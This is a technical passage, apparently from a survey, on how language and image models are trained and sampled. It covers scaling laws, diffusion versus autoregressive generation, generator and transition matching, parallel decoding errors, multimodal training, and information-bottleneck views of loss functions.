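That comparison puts diffusion at a disadvantage. The usual diffusion loss is an upper bound on the true loss, and it averages over random orders of filling in tokens, which the model never uses when generating text. When Wang and colleagues scored the same networks in the order they do use, the multiple fell to 12.8, although the fitted loss changed by only about 0.05. Because the exponents are so small, a slight change in how the loss is measured produces a large change in the estimated computation.

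Wang and colleagues reduced the gap further by using a separate encoder and decoder and having the model denoise short blocks from left to right. The multiple was 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of four. A block of one token would amount to autoregressive generation, so some of this gain comes from making the diffusion model more autoregressive.

### Why the loss might follow a power law

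One explanation is based on the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which they vary. In $d$ dimensions, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes $2^d$ times as many examples. If the error depends on that distance, the loss is a power law in the number of examples, with an exponent that gets smaller as the dimension rises. The falling exponents for larger pictures in the 2020 experiments fit this account, if larger pictures vary in more ways. To predict an exponent, one would need to measure the dimension separately.

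Another explanation treats knowledge as a long list of skills or facts, some needed far more often than others. Suppose the frequency of the $k$th skill is proportional to $1/k^2$, and a network learns the most common skills first. After it learns ten skills, the remaining frequencies add up to about 0.095, and after a hundred, about 0.010. The loss from missing skills then follows a power law whose exponent depends on how quickly the frequencies decline. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs of this for several simplified problems. It also cites experiments on random walks through graphs, where power laws appeared although the data had no explicit power-law structure, so a power law in the data can't be the only cause.

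A third explanation concerns how the network represents features. A layer whose representation has $m$ numbers can hold only $m$ perpendicular directions, but a network can store more than $m$ features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this in a toy model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. With weak superposition, the network represents only the most common features cleanly, and the loss depends on feature frequencies, as in the skills account. With strong superposition, the network represents all the features, but the features interfere with one another. The average squared overlap between two random directions is $1/m$, so the loss falls as $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies.

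Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and match the toy model. The Chinchilla exponent also agrees with the toy model. If depth grows in proportion to width $m$, the number of weights $N$ grows as $m^3$, so $1/m$ scales as $N^{-1/3}$, and the exponent of 1/3 is close to the fitted 0.34. This account could explain why different data can have similar exponents. In the early-fusion models of Shukor and colleagues, $\alpha$ was between 0.297 and 0.311 for captions, mixed documents and plain text. But it was 0.71 for their mixture-of-experts model when measured by active weights, so a general explanation would also have to cover architecture.

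Simon and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that no framework could robustly predict scaling exponents from the data and architecture across realistic settings. They added that the exponents may also depend on the optimiser.

### Predicting an exponent for language

Simon and colleagues regard the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as recent progress on this problem. That work uses two measurements of the text and covers the case where data, not model size or computation, limit the loss.

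Tokens that are close together tend to be related, and the relation weakens with distance. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the correlation between tokens $n$ places apart falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$ (this $\beta$ is not the one in the Chinchilla formula). With $P$ tokens of training data, random error in estimating such a correlation is about $P^{-1/2}$. A network can therefore detect a relation only while $n^{-\beta}$ exceeds $P^{-1/2}$, which gives a longest useful distance of

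$$n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

Longer context also makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$. If the network quickly learns to use everything within reach, its loss depends on $n^*$ alone, and substitution gives

$$L(P)-L_\infty\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, $\gamma$ was 0.325 and $\beta$ was 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.265 and 0.94, which gives 0.141. Small transformers trained from scratch on each collection had loss curves consistent with these predictions, and none of the formula's constants were fitted to the slopes of those curves. With these exponents, ten times as much data should remove about 35% of the excess loss on the stories and 28% on Wikipedia.

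Cagnetta and colleagues' prediction uses trained models as well as raw text. They estimated $\gamma$ from the models' losses because long passages rarely repeat. Several architectures gave matching values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. A more serious limit is that the useful distance in their experiments was only a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more.

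Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep architectures may have the same scaling exponent on the same data and differ only in a multiplying constant. The parallel curves that Wang and colleagues measured for autoregressive and diffusion models fit this pattern, although their laws relate loss to computation and omit the loss floor. A law for image diffusion would need different measurements because the parts of an image have no single order.

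### What the loss says about behaviour

A scaling law for loss describes a model's behaviour only if the loss itself does, and losses for different kinds of data have no common scale. Even the same photographs give different losses at different resolutions. In the 2020 experiments, the floor was 3.12 per token for pictures of 8 by 8 pixels and 2.20 for pictures of 32 by 32. The larger pictures have sixteen times as many tokens, so the floor per picture was about 6,800 for them and 600 for the smaller ones. An image diffusion model's loss is the squared error in its estimate of noise, so it isn't comparable with either figure.

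Within one kind of model, lower loss usually goes with better performance. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many weights, on all 19 parts of The Pile, a text collection. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51, tied in two and scored lower in four. One of the four was college mathematics, where Chinchilla scored 32% and Gopher 37%, although Chinchilla had the lower loss on The Pile's mathematical text. Some of these gaps may be noise, but the average loss does not determine the result in every subject.

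Henighan and colleagues found a closer match in generated mathematics problems. Models that performed equally well on problems like those in training did about equally well on harder ones, whatever their size. Improvements in loss also carried over to benchmark accuracy in the October 2026 comparison of language models.

The relation is looser for images. Chickering and colleagues found that several measures of image quality follow power laws in computation, but that the best way to divide computation between weights and data depends on the measure. FID and KID, which compare the statistics of generated and real pictures, improve most when data grows rapidly, while CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, improves most with larger models. When they trained simple classifiers on the networks' representations, accuracy was highest at far fewer tokens per weight than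 the number that minimised the loss. They conclude that no single measure can define the best use of computation.

Ge and colleagues argue that the diffusion loss is the right guide for the first stage of training. Unlike FID, the loss doesn't depend on the sampler, how strongly the sampler follows the prompt, or later tuning. The loss is therefore a fairer way to compare networks during training, but it doesn't reflect these choices, which affect the finished image.

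An average loss can also hide errors that people care about. Swapping the two nouns in a caption for a cube on a ball changes only a couple of tokens, and a sixth finger occupies very few pixels. Small improvements in loss can therefore matter. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image generators to classify photographs, classification kept improving with model size even after the generative loss had almost levelled off.

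Even two systems with the same training loss can fail at different rates. With the same weights, Dimple, the diffusion captioning system, made far more language errors in its usual decoding order than from left to right. Scoring a model in the order it uses to decode, as Wang and colleagues do, might capture part of that difference. It would not measure how readily a model declines to answer, which was largely what distinguished Llama from Gemma on *KGHaluBench*.

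## Text generation and diffusion as one random process

Scaling laws relate a model's loss to its size and data, but they don't describe how the model turns its predictions into a finished text or picture. Probability theory can describe this procedure for both autoregressive and diffusion models as a random process that starts from something simple, such as noise or an empty sequence, and changes it step by step into something that resembles the training data. The description is most complete for images, where it unites several methods that researchers had derived separately.

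### Four training targets that convert into one another

Diffusion training mixes a clean picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$$

The time $t$ runs from 0, a clean picture, to 1, pure noise. Meanwhile $\alpha_t$ shrinks from 1 to 0 and $\sigma_t$ grows from 0 to 1. Methods differ in what the network has to predict from $x_t$. The target can be the noise, the clean picture, the velocity (the rate at which $x_t$ changes over time) or the score (the direction in which the log-probability of noisy pictures rises fastest). Ranganath and Singhal (2026), in *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*, show how these targets are related. An estimate of the noise, $\hat\epsilon$, determines the other three:

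$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t},\qquad \hat s=-\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\sigma_t},\qquad \hat v=\dot\alpha_t\hat x_0+\dot\sigma_t\hat\epsilon$$

The dots stand for rates of change. Suppose a white pixel has the value 1, the noise is −1, and the mixture follows the straight path $\alpha_t=1-t$, $\sigma_t=t$, which is common in flow matching. At $t=0.25$ the noisy pixel is $0.75-0.25=0.5$. A correct noise estimate of −1 also gives the clean value, $(0.5+0.25)/0.75=1$, the score, 4, and the velocity, −2. The conversions are linear, so they also hold for the averages that a real network estimates.

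The four networks would be interchangeable if they were perfect, but real networks make errors, and the conversions change the size of those errors. Li, Zheng and Wang (2026) calculate the change in *Correlation Analysis of Generative Models*. When a network predicts noise, its error is multiplied by $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$ in the implied clean picture. In the pixel example, an error of 0.3 in the noise becomes 0.1 in the clean value, but at $t=0.99$ it would become about 30. When a network predicts the velocity on the straight path, its error is multiplied by $t$, which never exceeds 1. A sampler can correct a bad early estimate if it takes many steps, but not if it takes only a few. The choice of target also changes how much weight training gives to each noise level.

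### A random and a deterministic sampler

Adding noise gradually is itself a random process, which mathematicians write as $dX_t=f\,dt+g\,dW_t$. Here $f$ is a steady drift, $dW_t$ a small random shock and $g$ the size of the shocks. Given the score $s$, there are two ways to run this process backwards from noise to data:

$$dX_t=\left(f-g^2 s\right)dt+g\,d\bar W_t\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{dX_t}{dt}=f-\tfrac12 g^2 s$$

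The equation on the left keeps adding random shocks on the way back, while the one on the right adds none, so the starting noise determines its result. Ranganath and Singhal show that both equations produce the same distribution at every moment, because random shocks carry probability from crowded regions to emptier ones, and a non-random push in that direction changes the density in the same way.

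For example, suppose each data point is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the forward process adds noise until the variance is 4. To reverse this, the deterministic sampler halves every number, so a start at 2 always ends at 1. The random sampler, also started at 2, ends at values scattered around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. Over all starting points, both samplers produce the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, even though they can take the same starting point to different values.

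The agreement requires an exact score and infinitely small steps. In practice, according to Ranganath and Singhal, the random sampler can give more varied results but adds its own noise, while the deterministic sampler is reproducible but can be inaccurate where the score changes quickly.

Flow matching learns the velocity directly. Training pairs each picture with a sample of noise and draws a path between them. Many paths can pass through the same noisy picture, so the network can at best learn their average velocity there. If the paths match those of a diffusion process, the result is the same deterministic sampler as before. But developers can choose other pairings and paths, and each choice gives a different velocity even when the distributions of noise and pictures stay the same. A variant called rectified flow makes the paths as straight as possible, so that a sampler can follow them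 accurately in a few large steps.

### Generator matching

All these samplers compute the next picture using only the current one and the time. A process with this property is called a Markov process. *Generator Matching* (Holderrieth, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for training a network to run any Markov process on any kind of data. The method uses the process's generator, which describes how the process tends to change over the next instant. For data made of real numbers, such as pixel values, the paper proves under some technical conditions that a generator can have only three parts: a velocity, random shocks and sudden jumps. For data with a finite number of states, such as words, only jumps are possible.

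A generator that leads to one known data point is easy to write down. The generator for a whole data set is the average of these, with each data point weighted by its probability given the current state. Suppose a sentence starts with every word masked, and the sampler reveals words at an even pace. Halfway through, a step of one hundredth of the total time reveals each remaining word with a probability of about 0.02. If the only sentence in the data were "a red cube on a blue ball", the last word would always become "ball". With many sentences, it becomes "ball" with the probability of that word given the words already visible, which is what a masked diffusion model learns to predict. The average is unknown at the start of training, but Holderrieth and colleagues prove that training on one data point at a time gives the same gradients as training on the average. This holds for a family of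 losses that includes squared error, and for no others.

An autoregressive model is a Markov process if the state is all the text so far, because the model chooses each new word using only that text. For example, "A red" contains everything the model uses to choose "cube". Holderrieth and colleagues therefore derive language-model training as an "edge case" in which the jumps happen at fixed times and in a fixed order. They make this point only in theory and did no experiments on text.

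The framework is more useful when it suggests models that nobody had built than when it redescribes a text as a state. Because generators can be added, a weighted average of two generators that produce the same distributions also produces those distributions. A sampler can therefore combine smooth motion with jumps. Holderrieth and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and measured quality with FID, where lower is better. Smooth motion alone scored 2.94, jumps alone 4.23 and the combination 2.49. The theory guaranteed that the combination would be valid, but it could not predict the improvement, because exact versions of all three samplers would have produced identical distributions. Most of the advantage disappeared with a more accurate solver for the smooth part, when smooth motion alone scored 2.48 and the combination 2.36.

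The framework also covers mixed data, such as a picture and a text generated together. A network updates each part by its own rule, but both updates depend on the current state of both parts, and the training loss is the sum of the two losses. Holderrieth and colleagues tested this kind of construction on proteins, which have a three-dimensional structure and a sequence of amino acids. They added jumps to an existing model without retraining it, and the share of its outputs that were distinct and passed a quality check rose from 0.38 to 0.48.

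### Transition matching and larger steps

A flow-matching step moves a picture by the average velocity. If a blurred shape could still become a cube or a ball, the average points somewhere between the two. This is harmless when steps are tiny, because the sampler can adjust the direction at later steps, but one large step could end at a picture that is neither. In *Transition Matching*, Shaul, Singer and colleagues (2025) instead train the network to pick one of the possible directions at random, with the right probabilities. They prove that this method becomes ordinary flow matching as the steps get smaller.

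Shaul and colleagues also built autoregressive versions, which make several passes over the picture and write it patch by patch in each pass. Each patch is a list of real numbers, whereas each element of ordinary text is one of a fixed set of tokens, so the framework does not cover text. The comparison between image models is unusually clean because all of them used the same 1.7-billion-weight transformer design and were trained on the same 350 million captioned images. They were scored on GenEval, which checks whether a picture has the objects, counts, colours and positions named in the prompt.

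| Method | Passes through the main network | GenEval, overall | GenEval, position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 256 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Transition matching, all patches together | 32 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Autoregressive, one pass over the picture | 256 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Transition matching, autoregressive, three passes | 768 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Transition matching was more accurate than flow matching with an eighth of the passes. In a separate timing test, it took 1.6 seconds per picture, compared with 10.8 for flow matching. The autoregressive version also reached flow matching's accuracy, but with much more computation. Since all the models had the same data and backbone, the differences come from the process and its training. But even the best method put objects in the right position only about one time in five, so a better process alone does not make placement reliable.

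### Masked diffusion as autoregression in any order

The link between the two kinds of language model is closer than a shared framework. Masked diffusion training hides a random selection of words and has the network predict each hidden word from the visible ones. For a text of two words, $a$ and $b$, the network sometimes predicts both from nothing and sometimes predicts one from the other. The average loss comes to

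$$\tfrac12\big[-\ln p(a)-\ln p(b\mid a)\big]+\tfrac12\big[-\ln p(b)-\ln p(a\mid b)\big]$$

The left bracket is the loss for writing the text from left to right, and the right bracket is the loss for writing it from right to left. *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (2026) gives a short proof that, for sequences of any length, the masked diffusion loss is the autoregressive loss averaged over all possible orders. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) even uses the two names interchangeably. The average usually gives every order the same weight. In *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025), however, each position has its own schedule for losing its mask, so training can learn to favour some orders over others.

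The order would make no difference for a perfect network, because $p(a)\,p(b\mid a)$ and $p(b)\,p(a\mid b)$ are both the probability of the whole text. A real network only approximates these four quantities, so the two products can differ. This is why the Dimple captioning system could make more language errors in one order than in another with the same weights. An any-order model also has far more to learn. In a text of ten words, a left-to-right model learns ten kinds of prediction, one for each position. An any-order model must predict each word from every possible selection of the other nine, which makes $10\times2^9=5{,}120$ kinds of prediction.

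### Two words filled in at once

A diffusion model that revealed one token at a time would be an autoregressive model that generates text in an unusual order. The main attraction of diffusion models is speed, which comes from filling in several tokens per step. *Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions* (2025) points out that the exact process reveals one token at a time, and that practical samplers depart from it when they reveal several at once, predicting each one separately.

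Suppose the answer to a question is a city, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. A perfectly trained model gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each for the first word, and "York" and "Angeles" one half each for the second. If the sampler draws both words at once, it produces "New York", "New Angeles", "Los York" and "Los Angeles" equally often. Half of these answers are wrong, even though the model's probabilities for each word were exact. If the sampler fills in "New" first and runs the model again, "York" has a probability of 1, so the error can't occur.

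More training cannot remove this error. *ParallelBench* (2025), a benchmark for parallel text generation, gives a lower bound on the gap between the model's distribution and the true one. The bound is set by how strongly the words depend on each other. For the two cities it is $\ln 2$ nats, or one bit, which is the information that both words have to come from the same city.

Always taking the most probable word does not fully solve the problem either. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the answer must be "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", but choosing the most probable word separately for each position produces "Harry Wars". With only two possible answers, this happens only if the model's estimates are slightly off, as real estimates usually are. The paper's remedy is to feed the model's tentative probabilities back into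 the network before choosing any words.

Other remedies choose more carefully which words to fill in together. *Stability-Weighted Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that separate predictions are nearly correct when the model is almost certain of each word. In the city example, no word has a probability above one half, so a cautious sampler would fill in only one word at first. *DAPD* (2026) uses the network's attention to estimate which positions depend on each other, and fills in together only those with no direct link. It ignores indirect links because checking them would take too long and leave too few words to fill in at once.

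Image generation has the same problem. The faster version of transition matching picks each patch's direction separately within a step. When Shaul and colleagues made the patches four times as large, so that more of the picture was decided jointly, quality improved for samplers with one to four steps but not for those with more.

### How many steps a diffusion language model needs

In the city example, using more steps reduces the error. Suppose the sampler assigns each word at random to one of $T$ steps. Both words of a city name land in the same step with probability $1/T$, and half of those cases go wrong, so the error rate is $1/(2T)$. That is 50% for one step, 5% for ten and 0.5% for a hundred. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) proves a similar result for text in general. With a suitable schedule, the sampling error is proportional to $1/T$ times a measure of how strongly each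 word depends on the others, until it reaches a floor set by errors in the network's predictions.

Whether a given number of steps is enough depends on what counts as an error. In a text with a hundred such city names, ten steps would get 95% of the names right, but the chance of getting all hundred right would be only 0.6%. That chance rises to 61% with a hundred steps and 95% with a thousand, which is five times the number of words. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* cites a proof that for simple models of text, in which each word depends only on the few words before it, a small number of steps gives a low error rate per word whatever the length. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (2025) instead considers whether the whole sequence is valid. Its guarantee requires enough steps that the sampler rarely fills in two words together, and a network whose errors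 shrink as the text gets longer. Diffusion is therefore better suited to fluent prose, where one odd word does little damage, than to a proof or program that a single wrong symbol can break.

This account fits the captioning test in which halving the number of steps greatly increased language errors but not invented objects. Filling in more words at each step should make neighbouring words clash more often, but there is less reason to expect it to change which objects the network identifies in the photograph.

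Some of the difficulty may be specific to masks. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) considers a problem in which the only valid texts are those on a long random list. While the sampler has revealed only a few positions, so many texts remain possible that each hidden position is close to a coin toss. If the sampler keeps guessing, its partial text soon matches nothing on the list. A network can therefore be accurate on partial versions of the listed texts and still give 50-50 odds on almost all the partial texts the sampler produces. With such a network, any masked sampler needs nearly as many evaluations as there are positions. Diffusion that replaces words with random words, or that adds ordinary noise, does not have this limit on the same problem. The result shows that the choice of noise can matter, but it may not matter for natural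 language, which has far more structure than a random list.

A diffusion model can generate text in fewer steps than an autoregressive model and still do more computation. In an autoregressive transformer, later words cannot change the vectors for earlier ones, so the software can store and reuse those vectors. In a standard diffusion model, every position depends on every other, and *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) notes that this prevents such storage, so each pass requires more computation. To generate 1,000 words, an autoregressive model processes one new position in each of 1,000 passes. A diffusion model with 100 steps processes 1,000 positions in each pass, or 100,000 in all. The diffusion model may still finish sooner because the hardware processes many positions in parallel.

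### Gains when data are scarce

Having to learn many predictions may help an any-order model when new text runs out. Each time training returns to a sentence, it hides different words, so the model practices new predictions, whereas a left-to-right model repeats the same ones. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* cites earlier work in which autoregressive models could be trained on repeated data about four times with almost the same benefit as from fresh text. Diffusion models gain more from repetition and, with enough computation, overtake autoregressive models trained on the same limited text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) likewise concludes that diffusion training gets more from each unique token when data must be repeated.

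*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) disputes the explanation and attributes most of the gain to randomly hiding part of the input, which developers can also do when they train an autoregressive model. When trained with random hiding and weight decay, autoregressive models matched or exceeded the data efficiency of diffusion models. If this holds at larger scale, the benefit comes from a training technique that is not specific to masked diffusion, and comparisons against autoregressive models without such regularisation would overstate what diffusion contributes.

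### Text and pictures from one network

Several multimodal models use both processes. When asked for a description and a picture of a red cube on a blue ball, such a model writes the description token by token, then adds a block of noise to the sequence and denoises it over many passes, with the text as context. Its training loss is a weighted sum of the next-token loss on text and the denoising loss on images. Generator matching uses a similar sum of losses, but it generates the text and picture together instead of finishing the text first.

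The designs differ in how much the two processes share. Transfusion trains a single transformer for both. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two looser arrangements. BAGEL combines separate sets of transformer weights for understanding and generating in one model. OpenUni and BLIP-3-o pass the internal activations of a language model to a separate diffusion network, so each is little more than two networks with a trained connection.

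Learning to generate images might help these models understand them. For example, a model trained to generate a cube on top of a ball might become better at recognizing that arrangement in a photograph. Su and colleagues tested this idea with three models of 1.3 to 3.6 billion weights. OpenUni generates images with its separate diffusion network, while Show-o and Harmon fill in masked parts of the image. They trained each model further to answer questions about images while also generating three versions of each input image: the original, a depth map showing how far away everything is, and a map dividing the picture into objects. For comparison, they trained the same models on the questions alone. The table gives the average score on five tests of visual understanding.

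| Model | Before extra training | Questions only | Questions and generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmon | 52.9 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| OpenUni | 69.1 | 70.5 | 72.1 |
| Show-o | 47.3 | 46.7 | 48.1 |

Adding generation to training on questions raised scores by about 1.5 points, and it helped every model on every test. Some gains over the original models are larger, but they include the effect of the questions. On a test of spatial relations, for example, OpenUni's score rose from 66.69 to 72.18 with questions alone and to 73.90 with generation added.

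It is less clear that generation itself was responsible. The depth and object maps came from specialised vision networks, so the models received information that the question-only versions did not. An earlier method that trained the models only to reconstruct the image improved their image generation but gave little or no consistent gain in understanding. The benefit may therefore come mainly from learning about depth and object boundaries, which a model could perhaps also do without generating images. Training on questions alone had a much stronger effect on image generation, reducing Harmon's GenEval score from 71.37 to 0.30 out of 100. A shared network can therefore lose one ability while it is trained on the other.

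### The learned distribution and the outside world

An exact sampler for these processes provably reproduces the data distribution. In practice, a network has only a finite training set, and if it minimised its loss perfectly on that set, the exact sampler would return only training examples. Image generators sometimes copy a training picture, but they usually produce new ones, including impossible ones such as the mixed triangle and pentagon. Both the useful novelty and the errors arise because the network did not learn the perfect solution, and the framework does not predict which imperfect solution it learns instead.

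Ranganath and Singhal list four reasons why a model's outputs can differ from the data: the network may be unable to represent the right score or velocity, the network may have learned it badly, the sampler's steps may be too large, or the sampler may not match the process used in training. Most analyses treat either the learning or the sampling as exact, but practical systems need error bounds that cover both. It is also unclear when a learned score or velocity remains reliable in regions that training did not cover, which a sampler can enter after a few small errors. Wu and colleagues observe that current image generators produce images that look convincing but still fail at puzzles that require exact spatial arrangement. Describing every picture as a point moving towards the data does not explain why these errors should be more common than others.

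Agents fit the framework only formally. If the state is defined as the full record of an agent's calls and the replies it received, the record grows like a text. But the agent's model generates only some of the steps. The rest come from a web page or a database, and these replies depend on what the agent has just done. Generator matching trains on samples from the distribution that the process should end at. An agent that books a flight has no such collection of finished records for the situation it has created, and its success depends on whether the flight is booked, not on how closely its record resembles the training data.

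## Loss functions as choices about what information to keep

Describing generation as a random process doesn't explain which of many imperfect solutions a network learns. Researchers use information theory to study this question by working out which information from its input a network must keep to achieve a low loss, and which it can discard. Two recent frameworks use this idea to classify dozens of training methods, including several that connect images with text.

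### Mutual information and the bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If someone tosses two fair coins separately, seeing the first tells us nothing about the second, and their mutual information is 0 bits. If the coins are welded together so that they always agree, it is 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If they agree 90% of the time, the formula gives

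$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=0.9\log_2\frac{0.45}{0.25}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.25}\approx0.53$$

Tishby and colleagues built the information bottleneck on this quantity in 2000. A network turns an input $X$ into a representation $Z$, which should help predict a target $Y$. The loss charges for everything that $Z$ retains about the input and gives credit for what it reveals about the target:

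$$L=I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y)$$

Suppose the input records two separate coin flips and the target is the first one. Keeping both flips gives a loss of $2-\beta$, keeping only the first gives $1-\beta$, and keeping neither gives 0. Keeping the second flip always adds 1 to the loss, and keeping the first lowers the loss only if $\beta$ is above 1. If the target matches the first flip only 90% of the time, the amount subtracted falls from $\beta$ to $0.53\beta$, so keeping the first flip lowers the loss only if $\beta$ is above about 1.9.

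### Prediction as compression

Prediction also has an older link to lossless compression, which discards no information. An efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a symbol to which the model gave probability $p$, so better predictions produce smaller files. The next-token loss is this length measured in nats instead of bits, so a loss of 1.39 equals about 2 bits. The loss of 1.94 from the Chinchilla formula corresponds to 2.8 bits per token. If tokens average four characters of eight bits each, the text shrinks to about 9% of its original size.

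In 2023, researchers compressed images and audio with a language model trained on text. This suggests that next-token training can produce a predictor useful well beyond text. But the recipient needs the same model to decompress the file, and its 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A lossless code must also record the grain of a photograph as exactly as a cube in the picture, whereas the bottleneck is meant to separate the two.

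### Choosing what to compress and what to reconstruct

The original bottleneck has one input, one representation and one target. Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Martini (2023), in *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck*, use a version for any number of variables. A designer draws two diagrams. The encoder diagram shows which data the network compresses into which representations, and the decoder diagram shows what those representations have to predict. The loss has the same form as before:

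$$L=I_{\text{encoder}}-\beta\,I_{\text{decoder}}$$

Each arrow in the diagrams adds a mutual-information term, which the designer replaces with a bound that a network can compute. The bound for an encoder arrow is a penalty on how much each example's representation differs from a standard bell curve. The bound for an arrow from a representation back to the data is the squared reconstruction error. For an arrow between two representations, another network estimates the information they share.

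With a photograph and its caption as the two kinds of data, different arrows give different methods:

| Method | What the network compresses | What the result must predict |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE (variational autoencoder) | Photograph | The same photograph |
| DVIB | Photograph | Caption |
| β-DVCCA | Photograph | Photograph and caption |
| DVSIB, the new method | Photograph and caption, separately | Each original, and the other representation |
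| CLIP | Photograph and caption, separately | The other representation |

CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, fits less neatly than the others. Its encoders add no randomness, and Abdelaleem and colleagues derive its loss by letting $\beta$ grow without bound, which removes the penalty for retaining information and leaves only the limited length of the vectors to force compression. Even then, the loss equals the negative mutual information only if the probability of an image vector given a caption vector is the same as the reverse. Abdelaleem and colleagues call this condition very restrictive, and without it the formula needs a correction term. They suggest that training on the mutual information itself might improve on CLIP, but leave the experiment to others.

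### Tests on paired images

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested the methods on pairs of handwritten digit images. One image in each pair was rotated and resized, the other had a noisy background, and the two had only the digit in common. The researchers trained the networks on the pairs without labels, then trained classifiers to identify the digit from each representation, using either a linear rule or a small neural network.

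| Representation | Noisy digits, linear | Noisy digits, neural network | Rotated digits, linear | Rotated digits, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 90.8% | 92.8% | 57.8% | 92.8% |
| β-VAE | 96.3% | 98.4% | 84.4% | 93.3% |
| β-DVCCA | 95.4% | 97.5% | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| DVSIB | 97.8% | 98.3% | 92.9% | 93.9% |

DVSIB has a clear advantage with the linear classifier, but that advantage nearly disappears with the neural network. The β-VAE had therefore kept almost as much usable information about the digit, but in a form that was harder to extract. Mutual information does not reflect this difference, because it stays the same under any reversible transformation of a representation. A basic objection to information-theoretic accounts of learning is that they leave out the computation needed to use the information. Some researchers have responded by defining information relative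 to an observer with limited computing power.

DVSIB also learned from fewer examples than the β-VAE. According to the fitted curves, ten times as much data cut DVSIB's error by about 55%, compared with 36% for the β-VAE. On a harder set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, DVSIB identified 23.75% of the noisy images, while the β-VAE identified 13.93%.

The evidence for the compression penalty itself is weaker, although SciTechDaily quotes Nemenman as saying that many successful methods compress data "just enough" to keep what predicts the result. On the digits, DVSIB stayed within 5% of its best accuracy for any $\beta$ from 2 to 1,024. On the photographs, all the methods did best at 1,024, the weakest penalty tried.

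In a test with a larger network, the researchers set the weight on the penalty to zero, and the network reached 58.6% on the 100 classes with representations of 128 numbers. Barlow Twins, an established method for learning from pairs of images, gets about 50% at that size. But the researchers had started from an encoder already trained with an improved version of Barlow Twins, which itself gets about 60%. The experiments therefore give more support to choosing carefully what a representation must predict than to penalizing what it retains.

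### Matching neighbours

Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, describe losses in terms of neighbours. For each item $i$, a target distribution $p(j\mid i)$ specifies which other items should be its neighbours. The network's representations imply a second distribution, $q(j\mid i)$, in which similar items are likely neighbours. The loss sums the mismatch between the two over all items:

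$$L=\sum_i\sum_j p(j\mid i)\ln\frac{p(j\mid i)}{q(j\mid i)}$$

Suppose a photograph shows a red cube on a blue ball, and one of three captions describes it correctly. If the network gives the correct caption a similarity of 2 and the others 0, then $q$ for the correct caption is $e^2/(e^2+1+1)\approx0.79$. Its target probability is 1, so this photograph contributes $-\ln0.79\approx0.24$ to the loss.

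Other choices of neighbour give other methods. If the neighbours are two altered versions of one photograph, the method is SimCLR, a common way to train image networks without labels. Pairing a photograph with its class gives ordinary classification, and pairing a text with its missing token gives masked language modelling. If the context is only the earlier text, the same formula becomes the next-token loss.

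Alshammari and colleagues place more than 23 methods in this scheme, although some fit only loosely. Principal component analysis, which summarises data with fewer numbers, fits only as a limiting case, and VICReg, an image method, fits only without one of its terms. DINO, which is also widely used for images, does not have the required form, so the scheme cannot describe every possible loss.

The scheme also led Alshammari and colleagues to a new method. Some of the images that training treats as non-neighbours will show the same kind of object, so the method gives every item a small share of the target probability. In the caption example, the target might become 0.8 for the right caption and 0.1 for each of the others.

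They combined this change with a clustering loss and wider neighbourhoods to sort photographs into 1,000 classes without labels. With a medium-sized network, this reached 64.75% accuracy, compared with 58.62% for TEMI, the best earlier method. The version without the other changes already scored 63.03%, so most of the gain came from combining the two types of loss. The claimed improvement of about 8% is harder to check because it is for a larger network, for which they report no TEMI score.

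CLIP fits this scheme without the restrictive condition, because I-Con requires only that a loss compare two distributions, not that it equal a mutual information. So one loss can belong to two unifying frameworks for different reasons. *Beyond I-Con* (2025) explores other ways to measure the distance between the two distributions, which gives designers a third choice besides $p$ and $q$.

### Measuring information in a trained network

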